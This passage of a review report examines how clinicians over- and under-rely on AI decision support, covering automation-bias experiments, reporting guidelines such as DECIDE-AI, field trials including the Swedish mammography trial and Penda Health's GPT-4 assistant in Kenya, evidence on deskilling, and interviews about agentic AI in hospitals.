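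The researchers conclude that vendors should put most effort into reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But reading took longer when the software marked more areas, with the median time rising from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The pilot had only ten readers, who always read unaided first, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms.

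In a 2025 experiment that RSNA describes, AI had a better effect on where radiologists looked. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they were more accurate and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. This result is compatible with the previous one, because marks that draw a reader's eyes to one cancer can also draw them away from an unmarked one.

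### Stated confidence

Dratsch's first suggestion was to show how likely each output is to be right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

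This is encouraging, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because a benchmark figure is the same for every patient and doesn't help a doctor decide which advice to doubt. The researchers based the case ratings on the average judgement of three different language models rather than ChatGPT's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion. A model that rates its own answers might rate wrong ones highly, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could make doctors more likely to accept it.

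Showing a system's uncertainty can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed areas of disease that an AI system had outlined on MRI scans. When they could see how uncertain the system was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their time per review fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The display may have shown them where to look, which would be a benefit, or it may only have reassured them. Trust ratings and review times don't distinguish between these explanations.

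### Withholding doubtful advice

Software could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 US clinicians and nine vignettes of acute respiratory failure. Everyone completed the first three vignettes without AI. For the other six, one group saw every prediction, while the second saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions from the second group to make the system less perfect. The table covers the decisions for which predictions were withheld from that group.

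| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the unnecessary extra treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment, a statistically significant rise from 31% to 42%. Missed treatment may also be the worse error, because delaying antibiotics for a patient with severe pneumonia can be more dangerous than giving an unneeded dose.

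The clinicians had to confirm in advance that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it to mean the patient did not. Alternatively, the diagnoses still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the one the software had left out.

Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that familiarity helps, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The experiment also favored the software, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to find every wrong prediction, which no product could do on a ward.

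In the standards' terms, a deferral is a handover of a decision to the clinician. The experiment suggests that the clinician can miss the handover even when the message is on the screen.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the advice has reduced over-reliance in other research. The results for diagnosis are less clear. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 US doctors to see a customised GPT-4 system's analysis of each vignette before or after forming their own view. The system then compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed.

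Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The doctors who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and about 7 points higher afterward. Some of that gain could have come from a second look at the case. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the AI's advice sometimes made a good answer worse.

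One reason for the weaker result may be that the doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answers seem to have influenced the system despite instructions to disregard them. A designer could avoid this by having the software produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's. Software that marks lung nodules doesn't have this problem, because it analyses the scan without the radiologist's report.

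Doctors are usually asked to decide first to protect them from wrong AI advice, but this trial provides little evidence on whether that works. The researchers did not add errors to the AI's advice, and the AI scored 87% on its own, so the doctors saw few wrong answers.

### Good advice ignored

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found far more under-reliance than over-reliance. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 readings (10%). When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 readings (86%).

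The AI therefore corrected 139 wrong answers and made 82 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 57 in about 5,350 readings matches the reported improvement of one percentage point. More warnings would have been the wrong remedy, because the dermatologists had already resisted most of the bad advice and were losing far more by ignoring good advice.

It is unclear why the dermatologists behaved so differently from the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. They had an average of 15 years' experience, and those with more experience relied on the AI less. They also gave an answer before seeing the advice, and people may be reluctant to change an answer once they have given it. If so, deciding first could protect doctors from wrong advice but also lead them to reject some correct advice.

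Doctors can rely on AI both too much and too little in the same task. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners looked at videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. AI raised their accuracy, but they disregarded correct guidance in about 16% of decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure increased the influence of AI advice, while professional experience reduced it. The paper cautions that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of accurate advice.

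### Stated trust, confidence and behaviour

The experiments give reasons not to judge a feature by whether doctors like it. The intensive-care doctors in Nagendran's experiment rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment found all three formats about equally helpful, although accuracy differed between them.

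Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who tended to trust technology also trusted the AI more and relied on it slightly more.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) measured radiology residents' confidence in their own classifications of mammograms before and after they saw an AI's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but they changed their classification in only 9.7%. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the mammograms twice, because no group reread them without AI.

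In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026), an experiment on early tooth decay, AI made participants more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Dental students and general dentists became less able to tell their good judgements from their bad ones, while dental radiologists largely kept that ability. Misplaced confidence could do harm even when the diagnosis stays the same, because a dentist who feels sure of a wrong answer may not ask a colleague.

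### Feedback and the effort of overriding

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used a simplified task to test whether doctors learn from experience where an AI fails. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients given the drug recovered, as did 20% of those not given it. The doctors learned the outcome after each patient.

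Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. How reliable they thought the AI was did not predict which patients they treated.

The doctors' own treatment choices made the error harder to see. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who looked at recoveries alone would think the labels were right. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

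The doctors knew only each patient's label, so following it at first was reasonable. A doctor on a ward has much more information, but gets slower and less clear feedback. The experiment suggests that hospitals should compare outcomes across treated and untreated patients, because individual clinicians are unlikely to work this out from their own cases.

Nearly every experiment here let clinicians reject the advice, so the freedom to override is not enough to prevent over-reliance. The effort of overriding also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. The task was not medical, but the same could apply to a nurse who has to find a physician before overriding a sepsis protocol.

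These trials have largely not tested plain warnings, such as a sentence in a manual. Everett and colleagues reminded all of their doctors that the AI could make errors, so they had no comparison group without a reminder. The traffic-light trial comes closest, but its warning was specific to each case.

### From vignettes to wards

These experiments deliberately included many software errors. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, and in Qazi's, the recommendations were flawed for three of six vignettes. A loss of 28 points on each faulty case averages 14 points across all cases when half are faulty, but 1.4 points when one in 20 is. This assumes that doctors accept each error just as readily when errors are rare, but doctors may be less suspicious then.

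*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) examined how residents read children's X-rays for fractures with and without an AI product whose errors were its own rather than planted. Using the AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The product helped on balance, but some of the residents' new errors were the kind that planted-error experiments are designed to reveal.

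The choice of participants also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of nine studies reporting automation bias used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. Experts doing tasks from their own work showed much weaker bias or none. Dratsch's radiologists are an important exception, since they were experts rating mammograms and still showed a large effect.

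Vignette studies could overstate or understate how much clinicians over-rely on AI on a ward. A clinician answering an online survey has nothing at stake and may take less care than one with a sick patient. But the clinician also has no interruptions, and the pathology experiment suggests that people rely on the software more under time pressure. A vignette also contains only what its author included, so a doctor reading one can't notice something unexpected, as Adam Hart did with the dialysis catheter.

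The software has also changed. Several of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes. As advice improves, doctors lose more by ignoring it, but the remaining errors become harder to spot. A hospital therefore can't assume that the balance between these two risks in a 2025 experiment still applies to the product it is buying. Results in practice may also differ from those in the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

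## Trials and observation of clinical AI in use

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians an AI assistant that checked their notes for mistakes. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after the visit, so a warning about a prescription could appear when the patient was already collecting the drug. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda coached these clinicians to type during the visit instead. An experiment with written cases would have missed this problem because it would not include patients collecting drugs.

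Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, argue that only evaluation in real settings gives reliable evidence of how healthcare AI performs and how safe it is. Staff receive a new alert amid other interruptions, and in intensive care one person may face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Staff also work in teams, so the person who sees the advice may not be the one who can act on it. In another field evaluation in Kenya, *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) found that the main barrier was poor fit with existing work, much of it on paper, rather than reluctance to use AI.

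Field studies can follow people for months, as they learn to use a tool, start to ignore it or come to depend on it. But researchers have less control than in an experiment, and several things usually change at once.

### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale studies in which clinicians use AI decision support on real patients. It lists what a paper about such a study should contain, but doesn't set a standard the product must meet. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups agreed on it. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. For those larger trials, the related guidelines SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover the plan and the results, respectively.

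*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reprints the May 2022 checklist. Ten of its 27 items, such as a statement of funding, would suit almost any clinical study. The other 17 are specific to AI, and many concern the people who use the system.

| Subject | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How the researchers recruited them, and their characteristics |
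| Training | How users became familiar with the system |
| Workflow | When staff use the system, who makes the final decision, and what changed in the care pathway |
| Actual use | How often staff used the system, and whether they used it as intended |
| Agreement | How often users agreed with the system, why they departed from it, and whether it changed their minds |
| Errors | How often the system, its hardware or its users went wrong, and why |
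| Human factors | The methods used, the results of a usability evaluation, and how users' performance changed as they learned |
| Modifications | Any change to the system during the study, and its effect |

The item on agreement would capture a case like Adam Hart's, including his reason for refusing the fluids, but it does not require researchers to separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. A paper could therefore comply in full without giving readers the data to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance.

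The usability item calls for an evaluation "according to recognised standards or frameworks". This is an obvious place for researchers to cite IEC 62366-1 or ISO 9241-210, though the checklist doesn't name either.

### How often studies comply

Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 glaucoma studies published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None cited DECIDE-AI.

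Nine of the studies came out before May 2022, the month the guideline was published, so they could not have cited it. They averaged 8.2 out of 28 points on the AI-specific items, and the nine published after that month averaged 8.4. The oldest study, from September 2020, had the highest score, 14. Some of the later papers were probably under way before the guideline appeared, so this comparison is a weak test of its influence.

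The low scores may also overstate the problem. The reviewers counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent. Judging by their titles, several of the studies tested how accurately an algorithm classified eye scans, so they may have had no clinician users to describe.

Larger trials have a similar gap. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI for Medical Use* (2026) checked published trials against CONSORT-AI. Nearly all stated what the AI was for, but only 33.8% fully reported how people interacted with it, and 36.5% fully reported an analysis of its errors. None fully explained how they handled poor-quality input data.

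Live studies are also scarce in some fields. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), a review that used DECIDE-AI to judge quality, found six eligible studies among 5,987 search results. Jabbour's vignette experiments concerned the same condition, so a hospital would have little evidence on whether their results hold on a ward.

### Breast screening in Sweden

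The largest trial in this section tested AI in Swedish mammography screening, where two radiologists normally read every examination. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared this standard with a system in which AI helped to decide whether each examination needed one reader or two, and also helped radiologists to detect cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

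The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and others that grew quickly afterwards. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial showed that AI was not appreciably worse, as it was designed to do, but not that AI was better. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, few enough that the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

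Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

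In the Nottingham laboratory experiment, readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. If that had happened often in the Swedish trial, and nothing had offset it, interval cancers should have risen. The trial found no rise, which is reassuring, although it could not rule out a modest one. The two results are compatible, because in ordinary screening the benefit from the cancers the software finds could outweigh even a large drop in detection of those it misses.

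The trial provides less evidence about how the radiologists and the software worked together. It tested sorting and marking together, so it can't show which of them led to the additional cancers being found. Detection rates also don't measure how often radiologists dismissed correct marks or accepted wrong ones. The 44% cut in readings may overstate the reduction in effort, because the examinations that still get two readers may be the hardest ones.

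Trials of this kind take so long that the product changes before the results are available. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A clinic that buys a later version in 2026 has to assume that radiologists will respond to its marks much as they did to those of the version tested.

### A sepsis alert that nurses screen

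Staff have much less time to respond to a sepsis alert than to read a mammogram. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* evaluated COMPOSER, a model that issues such alerts, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Nurses there referred about 55% of its alerts to a physician.

The researchers compared 705 days before the alert was introduced with 145 days after, using records of 6,217 patients with sepsis. They estimated that the share of patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share who received the recommended package of sepsis care rose by 5.0 points (2.4 to 8.0).

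The study had no randomised comparison group, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alert. The model adjusted for known differences between the periods but could not adjust for unrecorded changes, such as a new manager who took sepsis more seriously. Five months is also too short to show whether nurses would eventually tire of the alerts.

Some of the 45% of alerts that nurses did not pass on may not have been overrides. A nurse might not pass on an alert because the patient plainly had no infection, or because the team had already started treatment. The nurse rejects the software's output only in the first case. To measure its override rate, a hospital has to record the nurse's reason for not passing on an alert as well as which button the nurse pressed.

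The arrangement had nurses decide whether an alert deserved a physician's attention, a task Melissa Beebe said she lacked at UC Davis. The lower death rate is consistent with this being a good design, but it doesn't show that the design was better than sending every alert straight to a physician, because the researchers did not compare the two.

### Penda's first assistant

Researchers have studied Penda's assistant more closely than most deployed clinical AI. Most of its users are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda introduced the first version in February 2024 as a button in the patient's electronic record. Clinicians could press it to get written advice from one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and were free to ignore the advice.

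Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined the logs of 258,106 visits. Use of the AI tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months, with training and support from colleagues. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the advice they rated. However, they often did not press the button to request advice when they felt sure of a case. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask.

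Approval did not mean that clinicians acted on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians fully or partly followed it in 67 of those (58%), but they acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The team found no patient harmed as a result.

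At least part of that contrast may come from people's reluctance to revise a decision, rather than from a preference for bad advice. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the software endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by leaving the record alone, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it. The review also had no comparison group, so the reviewers could not be certain that the software had caused any particular change.

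### Redesigning it around the visit

Penda replaced the button in January 2025. The new version checks the record in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians can ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before they continue, though they don't have to change their decision.

Korom and colleagues describe several problems that came to light as clinicians tried it:

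- At first, the software ran its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician leaves a field in the record.
- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on an unfinished note, which produced a run of pointless pop-ups.
- Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still on its way.
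- In busy clinics the system slowed down badly. Testing before release had not shown this, and Penda discovered it by watching clinicians at work. After repairs, the average response took less than three seconds.

In ISO 9241-110's terms, the green tick shows what the system is doing. The timing of the check is more a matter of control, because a clinician can override or reverse a prescription at any point, but this is harder once the patient has heard the plan.

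### Fewer errors, but similar outcomes

Penda tested the new version by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. This let researchers compare how the two groups behaved in visits that triggered the same alerts, whether or not the clinician saw them.

At first, the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other. An unresolved alert may mean that the clinician rejected it, did not read it or never saw it, so this share is not an override rate either.

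Physicians who did not know which group a clinician was in then rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7 to 24) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) in the group with alerts. But they worked only from the written record, and the software encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in how clinicians described the visit. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

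A randomised trial began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure among their patients within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

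| | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Visits | Nearly 40,000 | 9,347 analysed |
| Encouragement to use the alerts | Coaching, champions and rankings | None added for the trial |
| Main measure | Errors in the written record | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | Fewer errors with the assistant | No significant difference |
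| Median consultation, with and without | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw percentages partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods, which may help explain the reversal, because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

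The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, an ambitious target when 98% of patients recover without trouble anyway. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a small one.

Clinicians' responses to the alerts may be part of the reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so it must have objected to many partial responses as well as refusals. The main problem with these alerts was that clinicians did not fully use good advice, as with the dermatologists in Küper's experiment. The earlier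 coaching might have helped, but the researchers wanted to observe routine conditions.

The comparison group may also have performed better than clinicians who had never used such a tool. Penda had offered the first version in all 16 clinics the year before, and some of the group may have used the second version until the week the trial began. Anything they had learned from the tool would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

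An alert can help only if the clinician sees it and acts on it. In the quality-improvement study, an infant with low oxygen died after the assistant raised several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen and the system did not yet record acknowledgements. In another case, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, for whom similar alerts were hidden by design. Korom and colleagues judged that the assistant might have prevented both deaths if the clinicians had seen and followed its advice.

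### Whether skills fade

Some clinical evidence supports Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills people need to take over. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy, doctors used it on some dates and worked without it on others.

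The researchers looked only at colonoscopies without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

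This result is worrying because it comes from real patients and from doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of other changes, such as a heavier workload. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

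The results with AI strengthen this objection. In the second period, doctors who had the software switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If the software helps at all, the rate should have risen unless something else changed. The data fit either a change in the patients or working conditions, or a decline in the doctors' own searching so large that the software only partly made up for it.

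Even if the software did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for an expert to lose an ability. The doctors may instead have grown used to a prompt and searched less actively on days without one. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, for example through regular sessions without AI.

Clinicians at Penda seemed to improve. The share of visits in which the software's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. Since these checks came before any advice on that part of the visit, Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved showed no lasting improvement.

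Penda's assistant comments after clinicians have made a decision, so they still do the thinking before they get feedback. The colonoscopy software points to a growth while the doctor is still looking. It is reasonable to expect clinicians to learn more from the first design and depend more on the second, but nobody has tested this by comparing the two designs in the same task.

Neither study settles what happens over years. A stronger study would introduce AI at some randomly chosen centres, keep the workload similar at the others, and regularly test both groups without AI. Agweyu and colleagues warned in their trial report that reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills, but the main clinical evidence they cited was still the Polish study. They called for research into which designs encourage clinicians to keep thinking critically. Obong'o and colleagues noted how little is known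 about the effects of taking such a tool away from clinicians who are used to it.

### Standards in field evaluations

Few published field evaluations appear to test a deployed clinical AI system against one of the ergonomics standards. The Penda studies followed reporting guidelines, including CONSORT-AI for the randomised trial, but did not report their usability work as conforming to IEC 62366-1 or ISO 9241-210. There was no regulatory reason to do so, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the assistant fell outside its remit.

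*Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (2026) comes closer, using DECIDE-AI to plan as well as report usability testing and a human-factors evaluation. But the software, which helps clinicians adjust doses of a blood thinner, follows fixed rules and contains no AI.

Makers may still follow the standards despite the gap in the journals. A medical device company normally sends its usability file to a regulator or keeps it for inspection, and has little reason to publish it. So outsiders can read how a product performed in a clinic or, occasionally, how its maker tested the interface, but can seldom compare the two.

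Without that comparison, good results in patients cannot show that a standard worked. Penda's assistant has features that several of the documents call for. It gives a reason with each alert, which resembles level 3 for users in IEEE 7001, and it lets the clinician disregard the advice, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Clinicians with the assistant made fewer errors, but they received the reasons, the colours, the pop-ups and the model's medical knowledge together. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, after Penda had made the system faster, adjusted its alerts and started coaching. Any of those changes could account for the improvement, and the clauses on interface design do not cover coaching.

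Disappointing results need the same caution. The trial's similar failure rates don't show that giving reasons is useless, because many clinicians did not fully act on the advice those reasons supported.

To test a single clause, researchers would have to vary one feature and keep the rest the same. For example, Penda could show every clinician the same red alerts but give only half of the clinicians the reasons. Physicians could then review a sample of alerts and count how often each group accepted sound advice and rejected unsound advice. Penda already records every alert and the final state of each note, so most of the work would be in the review. In the trial, 42 of 1,000 red alerts were rated unsafe or inappropriate, so the reviewers would need several thousand alerts to measure over-reliance with any precision.

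## Clinicians' accounts, product documents and incident reports

Researchers rarely vary one feature of a clinical AI system while it is in use, so hospitals and regulators also have to rely on less controlled evidence. Clinicians can describe what they would need before trusting a system, makers publish documents about their products, and staff and companies report incidents. All of this evidence is selective, because interviewers mostly hear from volunteers, makers decide much of what goes into a public summary, and an incident enters a database only if someone notices and reports it.

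### What clinicians ask of an AI agent

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. They looked for patterns across the transcripts, and a second researcher reviewed five of the 25 to challenge their interpretations.

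One nurse welcomed software that would coordinate a patient's next steps but "would still want to know what it has done" and where it had changed things. A physician needed to understand why a system acted before trusting it in clinical care. Another nurse wanted to know the reason for an action and what to do "if I disagree".

Mache and colleagues argue that clinicians may also need to see the system's current state, its intended next steps, and the conditions under which it will stop or call for a person. The participants they quote did not ask for these. The table applies both sets of needs to a hypothetical agent that arranges hospital discharges.

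| Information | Who raised it | What the agent could show |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Participants | "Moved the blood test from Tuesday to Friday" |
| Reason | Participants | "The clinic is closed on Tuesday" |
| How to disagree | Participants | A button that restores the old date and pauses the agent |
| Current state | Researchers | "Waiting for the pharmacy to confirm" |
| Next steps | Researchers | "Will send the patient instructions at 4 p.m." |
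| When it calls for a person | Researchers | "Asks a nurse if a medicine is out of stock" |

The standards already cover most of this. ISO/IEC TS 8200 requires a system to show its state to its controller, and level 3 for users in IEEE 7001 covers the system's reasons. Disagreement is harder to provide for, because by the time a nurse objects to the new date, the agent may have told the patient and cancelled the transport, so restoring the appointment would not be enough.

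The participants were more willing to delegate scheduling and paperwork than decisions that involve risk or judgement. They expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did, and several thought they would spend much of the time it saved checking its work. One nurse worried about never being able to relax after a shift, because the agent would still be running. Hospitals could reduce that problem by having staff formally hand over the agent at the end of a shift, as nurses already do with patients.

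These are mostly expectations, because such agents are not yet routine where the participants work. The researchers sent requests to 30 clinics and departments, which forwarded them to staff, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Every participant also heard a standard briefing about systems that pursue goals and start actions on their own, which may have prompted some of the concern about control.

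### Stated wishes and behaviour

*Establishing trust in artificial intelligence-driven autonomous healthcare systems* (Alelyani, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts recruited through LinkedIn. Only three had clinical job titles: an oncologist, a radiologist and a chief medical officer. The questions followed a list of trust measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including explainability, privacy and fairness, and the experts then named these three as important. Because the questions introduced these topics, the interviews don't show whether clinicians would have raised them unprompted.

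Reviews draw on more people, but their conclusions depend on the studies they include. Mache and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that health professionals' trust in decision support depends on transparency, training, usability, clinical reliability, human-centred design and keeping control. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis which found that some software for drafting clinical notes reduced mental workload, while results for diagnostic AI and decision support were mixed. *Transparency for Trust* (Islam, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and concluded that transparency fosters trust, but only five were experiments, and the studies had no common measure of trust.

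Clinicians' stated preferences may not match their behaviour. Several of the German participants said they would check the agent's work, but the intensive-care doctors in Nagendran's simulation hardly looked at explanations they rated as useful. One of the German nurses warned that people stop questioning a system "because it usually works".

The interviews are useful for deciding what to put on the agent's list of actions, but they don't show that anyone will read it. A hospital could test this by recording how often nurses open the list.

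### What manufacturers disclose

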